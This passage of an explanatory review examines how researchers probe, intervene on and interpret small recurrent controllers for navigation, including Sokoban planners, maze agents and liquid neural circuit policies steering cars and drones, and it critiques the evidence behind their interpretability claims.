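Direct evidence that small trained agents store landmarks seems scarce. The pink-wall study comes closest to testing this in a small controller, but it has the problem just described. Hawes and Nolan's 2026 agents are larger, and their cue was a yes-or-no signal that came on only inside the reward zone. It indicated when to stop, but not the distance or direction of anything. The activity that tracked location was similar with and without the cue. Lin and colleagues noticed that their 2025 agent tended to visit places with distinctive views before joining its habitual routes, which suggests that it used landmarks but doesn't show how it stored them.

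An older result gives better evidence that a network can store the shape of its surroundings. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), Kanitscheider and Fiete trained a network of 256 LSTM units to estimate position in randomly shaped rooms from noisy movement signals and occasional contact with the walls. They then froze the network and trained only new output weights to identify which of 100 rooms it was in. Late in each trial, these weights gave the correct room about 85% of the time, against 1% by chance. The hidden state therefore carried information about the walls, although the network had not been trained to identify rooms. The network only estimated position and did not control movement, so it was not a controller.

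Testing for landmarks with a decoder is harder than testing for position. Take the room with a lamp at L = (1, 3). The vector from the agent to the lamp is L − p(t). If a linear decoder can predict position as D h(t) + e, then

L − p(t) ≈ (L − e) − D h(t)

If the lamp is always in the same place, its position relative to the agent is a linear function of the agent's position. A linear decoder can therefore locate the lamp from any hidden state that linearly encodes the agent's position, and it can locate a fixed power socket that the agent has never sensed in the same way. To show that the agent remembers the lamp, the researcher must move the lamp between episodes, let the agent see it and then lose sight of it, and decode its new location from the hidden state. A decoder given only the current sensor readings should not be able to predict that location.

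### Decoders that are too strong or too weak

A powerful decoder can compute a quantity that the controller itself doesn't compute. Suppose the hidden state contains only the agent's current speed d and heading θ. The agent's eastward movement in one step is d cos θ. A linear decoder can't generally calculate this from d and θ, but a decoder with several layers can. Its success would show that the hidden state contained speed and heading, but not that the controller had combined them.

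Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained decoders on both real and random labels and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. To apply this to a room, a researcher could divide the floor into squares and randomly label each one A or B, keeping the labels the same in every episode. A decoder that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that, for identifying parts of speech, linear decoders were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy.

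Selectivity scores can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a decoding method scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The hidden state itself can make random labels easy to learn. If a controller had one place unit for each square of the floor, even a linear decoder could learn any labelling perfectly, and an excellent code for position would get a poor selectivity score. A comparison with an untrained network doesn't depend on random labels, so it is useful to run that alongside the selectivity test.

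Weak decoders cause the opposite error. The four cosine units described earlier store heading perfectly, but a linear decoder trained to output the angle in degrees will fail around due east, where nearly identical hidden states correspond to 1° and 359°. Training it to output the sine and cosine of the heading solves the problem. Other cases require a stronger decoder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the contents of a grid world from a language model, which is far larger than any controller discussed here. A linear decoder identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a multilayer one 75.7%. The linear result alone would have suggested that the model had little information about the grid. The stronger decoder still needs its own control task, however.

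Decoders fitted to hidden states cannot recover some spatial knowledge. Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but never in a new one. Their knowledge of the layout was in the weights, which are the same in every episode, so a decoder has no variation to learn it from.

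### Information that the agent ignores

*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that even a well-controlled decoder can find information that later parts of the network cannot use. In the light-following robot, for example, a decoder can find the sum l + r, but the wheels respond only to l − r.

The weights of a small controller allow a partial check of whether it uses a decoded signal. Let d be the average change in the hidden state when the agent is one metre further east and everything else is the same. The direct effect on the inputs to the motor units is V d, where V is the table of output weights. If the light robot had two hidden units that copied l and r, moving closer to the lamp would raise both by about the same amount, so d would be proportional to (1, 1). The left wheel's weights are −k and k, so its entry in V d would be −k + k = 0, and the right wheel's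 entry would also be zero. The signal could still be used in a recurrent network, because the change could affect later movements through W. A large value doesn't prove that the signal is used either, because other units may cancel the effect. The usual test is to edit the hidden state while the agent is moving and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

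## Interventions and analysis of the network's dynamics

Experimenters commonly intervene on a controller in four ways, and each tests something different.

### Silencing, clamping, editing and cutting

Silencing a unit, by setting its activity to zero, tests whether the behaviour depends on the unit at all, but the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a unit's activity varies between 0.8 and 1 and feeds a motor unit with a weight of 2. Silencing it lowers the motor unit's input by 1.8 on average, although the unit's variation never changed that input by more than 0.4. If the robot then drives in circles, it may be because one wheel has lost a constant input rather than a varying signal. Replacing the unit's activity with its average, 0.9, removes the signal but keeps the constant input.

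Clamping a unit means holding it at a chosen value, whatever its inputs, to see what that level of activity makes the agent do. To test whether a compass unit stands for east, an experimenter could hold it at its maximum and hold the other compass units at zero. A robot that needs to go west should then turn 180 degrees, so it will head south if it was actually facing north.

Editing the hidden state changes many units at once:

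h′ = h + αd

As before, d is the average change in the hidden state per metre east, and α is the size of the shift in metres. A homing robot that uses this signal should therefore miss by about α metres to the west. This is a better test of a stored position than silencing because the hypothesis predicts the direction and size of the error, and random damage is unlikely to match both.

Researchers often edit along the decoder's weights instead of d, but the two directions can differ. Suppose one unit's activity is x + n and another's is n, where x is the robot's position and n its battery level. The decoder recovers x by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Adding 0.5 to the first unit and −0.5 to the second raises the decoded position by 1. But it also lowers the battery signal by 0.5, which may itself make the robot change course.

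Cutting a connection means setting its weight to zero. The sending unit stays active and keeps its other effects, so the cut tests one path through the network. Cueva and colleagues cut connections to show that their Shifter units moved the stored heading and their Compass units held it.

### Compensation and abnormal states

Silencing a unit may have little effect because another unit does the same job. For example, if two fully active units each drive a sigmoid motor unit with a weight of 4, the motor unit's activity is 0.9997. Silencing either unit lowers it only to 0.98, but silencing both lowers it to 0.5, which would stop the wheel on Floreano and Mondada's robot. Someone who silenced the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

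Sensory input from the surroundings can also undo an edit. For example, if an experimenter shifts the stored heading of a robot that can see a lamp, input from the lamp may correct the heading within a few steps. The experimenter then has to repeat the edit at every step or hide the lamp.

The opposite error comes from interventions that put the network in an abnormal state. A ring attractor normally has one bump of activity, but clamping two opposite units at their maximum gives it two. The network might never enter this state in use, so the robot's behaviour there is a poor guide to how the network normally works. Cutting all the recurrent connections in Floreano and Mondada's robot carried the same risk. Useful controls include edits of the same size in random directions and hidden states copied from other moments of the agent's own activity.

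### How a Sokoban network stores a plan

Some of the most detailed interventions on a spatial controller come from work on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 of these puzzles.

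The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every square of the board. Each of its three recurrent layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one unit per square, all doing the same job. On a 10 by 10 board, the 96 channels contain 9,600 units. The fully connected block that picks the move has about 0.8 million parameters, and the kernel sizes imply at least 330,000 more in the recurrent layers. The total is over ten thousand times the 102 weights and biases of Floreano and Mondada's robot. The network is small only compared with large modern models, and people can analyse it mainly because the shared weights reduce the problem to 96 channels.

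Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel. Twenty of them represent planned box movements, each in one direction. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Ten channels do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Another 16 mark targets or carry the next move, and the remaining 21 have no clear interpretation. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

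A plan grows from activity beside the boxes and targets, which the kernels pass to neighbouring squares, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. A "box right" kernel, for example, extends a rightward path by one square. Weaker kernels start turns, so paths run straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative activity, and the same kernels carry it back along the path, erasing the dead end. When two directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the other until the more active one dominates.

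### Changing the route

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account with several interventions. To find which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recalculate it from the current view of the board. This erased the channel's memory but kept its activity at a plausible level, which reduced the risk of putting the network in an abnormal state. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't by itself explain the difference.

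Editing channels could also make the agent take a different next move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. It worked 99.7% of the time with four channels that carry just the next move, but this result is the least informative about planning because those channels lie immediately before the output, so editing them is almost the same as setting the move directly.

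The tests of the mechanism are more informative. In one puzzle with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active, as expected if those kernels make the network choose one. To test how the network erases dead ends, the researchers collected cases from 512 puzzles in which part of a plan had collapsed next to a square with negative activity, then forced that square's activity to be positive. The plan survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions.

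In another test, they wrote two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, into the starting hidden state. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, but the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two. It usually finds short routes because they are finished sooner, and no channel seems to store a route's length.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear decoders to edit the activations of a similar network. For each square, the decoders predict from which side the agent will next enter and in which direction it will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't. They built puzzles with a short and a long route. They added the decoder's weights for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the weights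 for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, decoded direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, decoded direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

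The random edits were scaled to the same size as the decoded ones. This control was necessary because some random vectors often rerouted the agent, although others hardly ever did. Random edits probably work because any large disturbance along the short route can disrupt a plan that runs through it. The decoded edits succeeded much more often. They marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples shown the network filled in the rest of the plan.

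Together, the two studies show that these networks use a stored plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different starting weights, which is much better evidence that it is general than a single evolved robot can provide. However, the agent sees the whole board, and the network has a separate set of units for every square. Training therefore produced the planning but not the allocentric grid, which the designers built in. The result doesn't show that a controller with a partial view would learn such a grid. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including how the agent decides when to switch between boxes.

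### Fixed points and limit cycles in a one-unit robot

Dynamical analysis looks at how a network's state changes over time, and the basic ideas need only one unit. Consider a robot in an east–west corridor whose single unit follows the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + s(t))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At each step, the robot moves 10h centimetres east, or west if h is negative. The input s is −3 when the robot touches the east wall, 3 when it touches the west wall, and 0 otherwise.

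A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Away from the walls, the fixed points are 0, 0.957 and −0.957. If h starts at 0.5, it goes to 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and on to 0.957, so that fixed point is stable. By symmetry, so is −0.957. The one at 0 is unstable, because a value of 0.01 grows to 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps growing. The unit can therefore store only which way the robot is travelling.

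When the robot reaches the east wall, h becomes tanh(1.914 − 3), or about −0.8, and the robot heads back west until the west wall reverses it again. The robot now repeats a closed loop of states, and it returns to the same loop if someone nudges h or moves the robot. This loop is a limit cycle. The state keeps moving around it, whereas on a ring attractor the state can rest at any point on the ring.

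A phase portrait plots these dynamics with h on one axis, the robot's position on the other, and an arrow at each point showing where the system goes next. For this robot, a two-dimensional plot covers every possible starting state. Two units and one position coordinate need a three-dimensional plot, which is about the limit of what people can view directly. As networks grow, it quickly becomes impossible to cover every state. With ten activity levels per unit, five units have 100,000 states and 128 units have 10¹²⁸.

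For those networks, researchers search numerically for fixed points or use principal component analysis to project the states onto the few axes along which they vary most. These projections can mislead, because a path that seems to form a closed loop in two dimensions may not close in the full state space.

### The agent and its surroundings as one system

The one-unit robot's limit cycle comes from the robot and the corridor together, not from the network alone. Without walls, the unit settles at a fixed point. A longer corridor slows the cycle without any change to the weights. Someone who recorded only h would see a regular oscillation and might mistakenly search for an oscillator inside the network.

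Randall Beer made this the basis of a research programme on minimal agents, which are simulated bodies controlled by a handful of continuous-time units. His 1995 paper *A dynamical systems perspective on agent–environment interaction* treats the agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, and behaviour as a property of the pair. The analysis therefore covers their joint state, which includes the hidden state, the agent's position and anything else that changes. An intervention on one part can then have effects through the other. For example, flipping the sign of h halfway along the corridor also changes which wall the robot reaches next.

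The coupling also means that a loop in the hidden state can be a by-product of a repeated route. A unit with the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + s(t) halves its previous value at each step and adds the input s. If the robot keeps walking the same circuit, s repeats and h soon repeats with it, tracing a loop even though the unit has almost no memory.

Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, applied dynamical analysis to a harder task. They trained recurrent networks to find the source of a simulated odour plume in changing wind, where the agent often loses the scent and has to search for it. The networks' population activity encoded task variables, such as the time since the agent last met the odour, and took distinct shapes during different phases of the search. These findings don't establish whether the networks use the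 encoded variables to guide behaviour. One could test this by increasing the stored time since the last encounter and checking whether the agent begins its search early.

### Limit cycles in maze agents

Two later studies added interventions. In both, an agent moved through random 10 by 10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked, and it saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it. It kept its hidden state whenever it returned to the start. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) used 128 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with about 53,000 recurrent weights and biases by the standard formula. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of maze and added arcade-style games and other types of recurrent network, with hidden states of 256 to 512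 numbers. The papers share a first author and report some of the same results, so they don't independently confirm each other.

After a few attempts at a maze, the agents settled on a route and their hidden states settled into a loop. To test whether these loops attract nearby states, both studies ran pairs of almost identical simulations and measured the distance δ between their states. Over K steps, the average rate of change is

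λ ≈ (1/K) log(δ_K/δ_0)

A negative λ means the states converge. If the distance falls from 0.01 to 0.001 in 100 steps, λ is about −0.023. Trained networks mostly had negative values and random ones positive values. The strength of the attraction is less clear because the 2025 study describes typical values of −0.1 to −0.4, but its plotted distribution peaks at −0.004. A disturbance would halve within seven steps at the described values, but would take about 170 steps to halve at the plotted peak.

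Li and colleagues also pushed the hidden state off its loop. It returned quickly in mazes and much more slowly in two games with many moving objects. This recovery shows that the loop is stable, but not that it stores anything useful. The forgetful unit above would also recover, because new sensor input overwrites its earlier state. Li and colleagues' explanation of the loops relies on the same effect, because repeated episodes produce repeated observations, which pull the hidden state into a cycle.

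Another of their tests is better evidence of memory. They started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating observations each time. The states settled into many different loops, only some of which produced the actions that would generate those observations in the maze. Since the inputs were identical, the differences between the loops must have come from the starting states. The network can therefore keep information that isn't in its current view.

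### Direction, distance and an injected memory

In the 2025 study, projections of the hidden states formed rings. States for similar directions lay close together on each ring, and the distance to the goal sometimes varied between the ring's inner and outer edges. To compare hidden states with routes more systematically, both studies turned each route into a blurred image and used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of hidden-state values and a weighted sum of image pixels that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the 2026 study, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7, and the matched patterns varied smoothly with the length and direction of the route.

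This analysis compared each route with the hidden state averaged over a whole cycle, so its "direction" and "distance" describe the route as a whole, not the agent's current heading or position. The control was also weak. Li and colleagues generated random hidden states that would produce the right actions, and these matched the routes in only about three dimensions, but they had no connection to what the agent saw. An untrained recurrent network given the same observations might have matched the routes much better, since similar routes give similar views.

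Both studies then tested whether the agents used this information. An agent new to a maze usually took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When the researchers gave it the hidden state of an agent that had already solved that maze, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the dimensions most strongly correlated with the routes and replaced the rest with noise. When they replaced only the strongly correlated dimensions with noise, it took about 250 again.

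Noise in one set of dimensions did no harm, while noise in the other removed the benefit. Abnormal states alone would not easily explain that difference, which makes the pair of tests well designed. The introduction to the 2025 study also claims that disturbing the important dimensions doubles path length and halves the success rate, but the results section gives no figures for either.

The agents evidently use a stored solution to the maze. This result goes further than the memory transfer between blind agents because it narrows down which part of the hidden state matters, but it doesn't show what that part contains. It could be a list of turns, a direction to the goal or a full map, since each would let the agent skip its exploration and would correlate with the shape of the route. To distinguish these, an experimenter could shift only the component linked to direction by a quarter-turn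 and check whether the agent sets off 90° from its usual course. The experimenter could also block the remembered route after injecting the memory. An agent with a map should take a sensible detour, while one with a list of turns should run into the obstacle and start exploring again.

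## Compact controllers tested on cars and drones

Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, which were tested only in simulation, neural circuit policies (NCPs) have steered a real car and real drones from camera images. Their developers say that people can understand these networks one unit at a time. Nearly 99% of the trainable parameters in the car's system are outside the 19 neurons that its controller is usually said to have.

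### Four layers wired by a random rule

An NCP's worm-inspired wiring has four layers. Sensory neurons take in the measurements, interneurons and then command neurons combine them, and motor neurons produce the commands. Connections run forward from one layer to the next, except that command neurons also connect to one another.

The 2018 parking rover used the wiring of an actual worm circuit. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, replaced this with a procedure that draws the connections at random before training:

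1. Each sensory neuron connects to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons.
2. Each interneuron connects to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.
3. A fixed number of connections link randomly chosen pairs of command neurons.
4. Each motor neuron receives connections from a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.

Any interneuron or command neuron left without input gets the average number of inputs for its layer. Each connection is equally likely to excite or inhibit, chosen at random. Training then adjusts the connections but adds no new ones.

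In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used this design to keep a car in its lane. Their network has 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, and it receives 32 features of the camera image as input. If every feature and every control neuron connected to every control neuron, there would be 32 × 19 + 19 × 19 = 969 synapses, so about 74% of the possible connections are absent.

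It isn't clear how much the worm-like wiring helps. In 2018, Hasani and colleagues compared the rover's worm-like circuit with randomly wired circuits of the same size on three simulated tasks. The worm circuit did better on all three. At balancing a pendulum, it averaged 866 against 138, though both scores varied widely between runs. In *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) treated connections as pipes and calculated how much could flow from sensors to motors. The worm circuit carried 15% more than some random networks with a similar layout. Most of that advantage disappeared when the random networks could not connect the same two units twice, a restriction that has little to do with the worm's particular wiring.

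### The liquid time-constant equation

The units of an NCP follow an equation from Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*. For one unit, it is

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

Here x is the unit's activity and I its input. The time constant τ sets how slowly the activity fades when there is no input. The function f gives the strength of the current input, and A is the value toward which that input pulls the activity. Rearranging the terms makes the equation easier to read:

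dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)(A − x)

The term −x/τ makes the activity decay toward zero. The other term pulls it toward A, more strongly when the input is stronger.

Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. With no input, f is 0 and the activity falls by 63% every second. If the input raises f to 4 per second, the activity settles at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and its distance from that value shrinks by 63% every 0.2 seconds. The input therefore changes both the value the activity settles at and how fast it gets there, and the name "liquid" refers to this variable speed.

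A unit like this has a short memory because its activity leaks away unless something keeps driving it. Hasani considers this an advantage for lane keeping, because a driver doesn't need to recall the road from more than a few seconds ago. He argues that an LSTM, which can preserve signals for much longer, may learn accidental links between events far apart in time in the training data. But a short memory would be a handicap in path integration. The connections between command neurons could in principle hold a signal for longer, but training on lane keeping does little to encourage this.

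### From a camera feature to a steering command

To run the equation on a computer, Hasani updates each unit in small time steps:

new x = (c x + g r + s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + …) / (c + g + s₁ + s₂ + …)

This is a weighted average of the unit's previous activity x, its resting value r and one value E for each incoming connection. The constants c and g are the weights of the previous activity and the resting value. The weight of a connection, s, depends on the activity y of the unit that sends it:

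s = w σ(γ(y − μ))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, w the connection's maximum strength, μ its threshold and γ its steepness. If the weights are positive, the average stays within the range of the values being averaged, which is a useful starting point for proofs about the controller.

An example chain has one sensory neuron, one interneuron, one command neuron and one motor neuron. In this example, the sensory neuron's value jumps from 0 to 1 when the kerb is close on the right, and negative motor activity steers left. The parameters are c = g = 1, r = 0, w = 3, γ = 10 and μ = 0.5 throughout. The connections to the interneuron and the command neuron are excitatory (E = 1), and the connection to the motor neuron is inhibitory (E = −1).

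In the first update, the connection to the interneuron has weight 3 × σ(5), or about 2.98, so the interneuron's activity rises to 2.98/(1 + 1 + 2.98), or about 0.6. In the next update, this raises the command neuron's activity to about 0.5. One update later, the motor neuron's activity falls to about −0.5 and the car steers left, away from the kerb. If the kerb stays close, the motor neuron's activity settles at about −0.7.

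The real controller is much harder to trace by hand. Its 19 neurons average 13 incoming connections each, so a change in one feature can affect the steering through many paths, some of which cancel out.

### Lane keeping on a test track

Lechner and colleagues tested their controller, the NCP, in two ways in 2020. In the passive test, networks predicted a human driver's steering from recordings made on public roads. In the active test, the NCP, a feedforward convolutional network, an LSTM and a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) each steered a real car around a private track. The researchers repeated the drives with noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 added to the input, and counted crashes.

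The LSTM had the best results in the passive test but drove badly when the input was disturbed. In the passive test, a network always receives the view the human driver saw, whereas on the track its own errors change what the camera shows next. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the NCP was more robust than networks orders of magnitude larger.

The track was narrower than public roads and had no lane markings. None of the networks trained on public roads drove well on it, so the researchers trained new ones on recordings of a person driving the same track. The noise tests therefore show how the networks coped with a degraded view of a familiar road, not with a new kind of road. The researchers chose each network's final weights by hand, balancing low error against how well they expected the network to generalise. They did not search the training settings exhaustively, so better settings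 might have changed the ranking.

### Counting the convolutional front end

According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the complete driving system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Under the update rule, each of the NCP's 253 connections has four parameters (w, γ, μ and E) and each of its 19 neurons has three (c, g and r), for a total of about 1,070. The other 74,000 or so must be almost entirely in the convolutional layers that reduce the camera image to 32 features.

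The system is still small for one that drives from images. Yuan (2020), reporting for the trade outlet Synced, wrote that it was 63 times smaller than the feedforward network, which would then have about 4.7 million parameters. Without its convolutional layers, an LSTM with 64 units and 32 input features has 4 × 64 × (32 + 64) = 24,576 weights, 97 times the NCP's 253 connections. (Yuan gives this ratio as 970, which seems to be ten times too high.) But both networks had convolutional layers in front of them. If these were the same size, the complete LSTM system had about 99,000 parameters, only a third more than the NCP system's 75,000.

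The front end can also make the controller harder to interpret. A person can read the NCP's connections and see that, say, feature 17 excites a certain interneuron. But what feature 17 responds to depends on tens of thousands of weights outside the NCP, so it may be unclear. The parking rover didn't have this problem, since it had no camera and received its coordinates directly.

### Drones that fly to a chair

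Tylkin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*, trained NCPs to fly to a goal and to avoid moving obstacles. They controlled a small commercial drone with a 200 KB network running on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very cheap computer. They argue that the low neuron count lets people interpret and question the controller at the level of single neurons. Neuron count is again an incomplete measure of size, because 200 KB could hold about 50,000 parameters at four bytes each.

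Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger set of flights for *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. Their drone started about 10 m from a red camping chair and had to fly to it using only its camera. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 m and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. They tested six networks 40 times each at four sites: the woods where they had collected the training data, another part of the same woods, a lawn between buildings, and a brick patio with other chairs nearby.

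| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) has the same kind of sparse wiring as the NCP but uses a formula that approximates the solution of the liquid equation. ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE are other continuous-time recurrent networks. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) processes a window of recent inputs without recurrence.

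The CfC was clearly the best network at the two unfamiliar sites. The NCP beat the LSTM on the patio, succeeding in 21 of 40 flights against 11, but the LSTM was slightly ahead on the lawn, with 25 successes to 23. In a separate test, each network flew ten times from 20 m away from the chair, twice as far as in training. The CfC succeeded nine times, the NCP five times and the LSTM never.

These results don't show that sparse wiring was responsible. The NCP and the CfC have similar wiring, yet their success rates on the lawn differed by more than 30 percentage points. The comparison didn't include a fully connected liquid network or a sparse LSTM, which could have separated the effect of the wiring from that of the equation. Repeated flights with one trained network also don't show how well another, trained from different starting weights, would fly.

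The task also required little or no spatial memory. Chahine and colleagues more than doubled their training data with artificial sequences, made by cropping still images so that the chair seemed to drift toward the centre and grow. They labelled these sequences with a simple rule:

turning command = 0.01 × horizontal distance of the chair from the image centre, in pixels

A chair 50 pixels off centre therefore produces a command of 0.5. This rule is similar to that of the lamp-following robot, which needed no hidden state.

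In longer flights, the drone visited several chairs in turn. The CfC completed 14 of 20 three-chair courses, and in another test it flew four laps of a triangle with 10 m sides. When the drone got close to a chair, a separate hand-written program took over and made the drone either climb 1.6 m or turn 120° to the right, so that the next chair was likely to come into view. The network therefore didn't need to store the chairs' positions.

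### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that are supposed to matter most for a network's output. Chahine and colleagues made theirs with VisualBackProp, which uses only the convolutional layers. At each point in a layer, it averages the activity across channels. Starting from the last convolutional layer, it enlarges the map of averages to the size of the previous layer's map, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this back to the original image. A spot with average activities of 0.9 and 0.8 in two layers gets a score of 0.72, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.09.

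This calculation doesn't use the recurrent units or the motor commands, so the map shows where the convolutional layers were active but not whether the controller used that activity. For example, Chahine and colleagues found that in some of their flights, the LSTM's front end picked out the chair but the drone still flew off course. They suggest the cause may have been a mismatch between what the front end and the recurrent part had learned, or a distraction in the scene.

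Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the car's network focused on the kerb and the horizon. Those would be sensible features to steer by, but a map of the network's focus can't establish that it uses them. A better test would be to blur the kerb in the camera image and compare the change in steering with the change from blurring an equally large patch elsewhere.

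Chahine and colleagues changed the drone's view by covering half the chair with a black curtain, rotating the chair, and altering the brightness, contrast, saturation and noise of recorded images. The NCP reached the half-covered chair about as often as the uncovered one. These tests show how well the whole controller performs when the view changes, but not whether it relies on the highlighted pixels.

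### Unit activity along a path

To see what a single unit in the controller tracks, which a saliency map doesn't show, researchers can colour each point on the agent's path by that unit's activity. Lechner and colleagues did this for the car and also used saliency maps. The rover study used coloured paths without saliency maps. Chahine and colleagues based their analysis of the drones on saliency maps.

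Hasani told AIhub that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". Plots of activity along a road are weak support for such a strong claim. On a fixed track, each place has its own bend, so a unit that responds only to left bends will look like a place cell. Driving the track in the opposite direction would help, because left bends would become right bends while the places stayed the same. Lechner and colleagues also plotted unit activity against the steering output, but these plots only show which units vary with steering, not which ones cause it. The added noise disturbed the whole controller, so it doesn't show what any single unit does. Silencing or clamping one unit at a time while the car drove would be a more direct test.

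Hasani and colleagues reported in 2018 that in the parking rover's controller, a command neuron called AVA was highly active during right turns and another, AVB, during left turns. They had themselves connected AVA to the motor neurons for turning right and moving forward, and AVB to those for turning left and moving forward. The wiring would therefore be expected to produce this activity, which doesn't suggest that the circuit had learned to store a heading.

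They also classified each neuron's contribution to the right-turn motor neuron. They plotted each neuron's activity against the motor neuron's and counted how often the line between successive points sloped up or down. Mostly upward slopes mean that the two neurons usually rise and fall together, which can happen without any causal link if both follow a third signal. As printed, the rule calls a contribution positive if upward slopes number more than half the downward ones, and negative if downward slopes number more than half the upward ones, so a neuron with 40 upward and 60 downward slopes meets both conditions. Since the paper sorts neurons into separate groups, the researchers presumably used a different rule.

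The rover followed one parking path, so its position, heading and the time since the start all changed together. A neuron active during the right turn might have been responding to any of them. Hasani and colleagues did not silence or clamp any neuron to find out which. They described the real rover's parking as reasonable but did not give a success rate.

### Tests by the developers

Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus co-wrote all four of the rover, car and drone studies, and Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner co-wrote all but the one by Tylkin and colleagues, so none of the four is an independent check on the architecture. The flight results may still be correct, but the developers chose the tasks, the competing networks and the training settings. An outside group could make the comparison more convincing by training several networks of each type from different starting weights and deciding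 before any test drive how to choose the final weights.

More recent work applies liquid networks to problems where memory matters more. *Modeling System Dynamics In Partially Observable…* (Stanusoiu, 2025), a TU Wien thesis, uses liquid time-constant and CfC networks to summarise past observations and actions for agents that can't observe everything they need at once. Such an agent has a reason to store its position or the location of something out of sight.

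## Whether fewer units or connections make a controller easier to interpret

Hasani's claim that people can identify the role of every cell in a driving controller depends partly on the controller's size. Someone could plot each of 19 neurons, follow all its connections and silence it while the car drives, but nobody could do this by hand for a million units.

Having fewer units helps even more when units can compensate for one another, because silencing them one at a time can then miss their effects. A more thorough experiment would silence every possible combination. That takes 31 tests for a five-unit network (2⁵ − 1) and about 524,000 for a 19-unit network, and both are feasible in simulation. A 512-unit network would need more tests than anyone could ever run.

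One of the clearest successes of very small networks is in modelling reward learning rather than navigation. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than standard psychological models did, and about as well as larger networks. A graph can show the whole mechanism of a one-unit network by plotting how each outcome changes the unit's activity from every starting value.

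But those networks only had to predict choices from earlier events in simple tasks, and a few numbers were enough to summarise the relevant history. A navigating controller may have to deal with position, heading, obstacles and battery level at once. If it has only a few units, the same units may have to represent several of these, and then a person can inspect every unit without being able to say what any of them stands for.

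### When units share jobs

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor. Its position x and battery level b both range from 0 to 1, and one unit has the activity

u₁ = 0.6x + 0.8b

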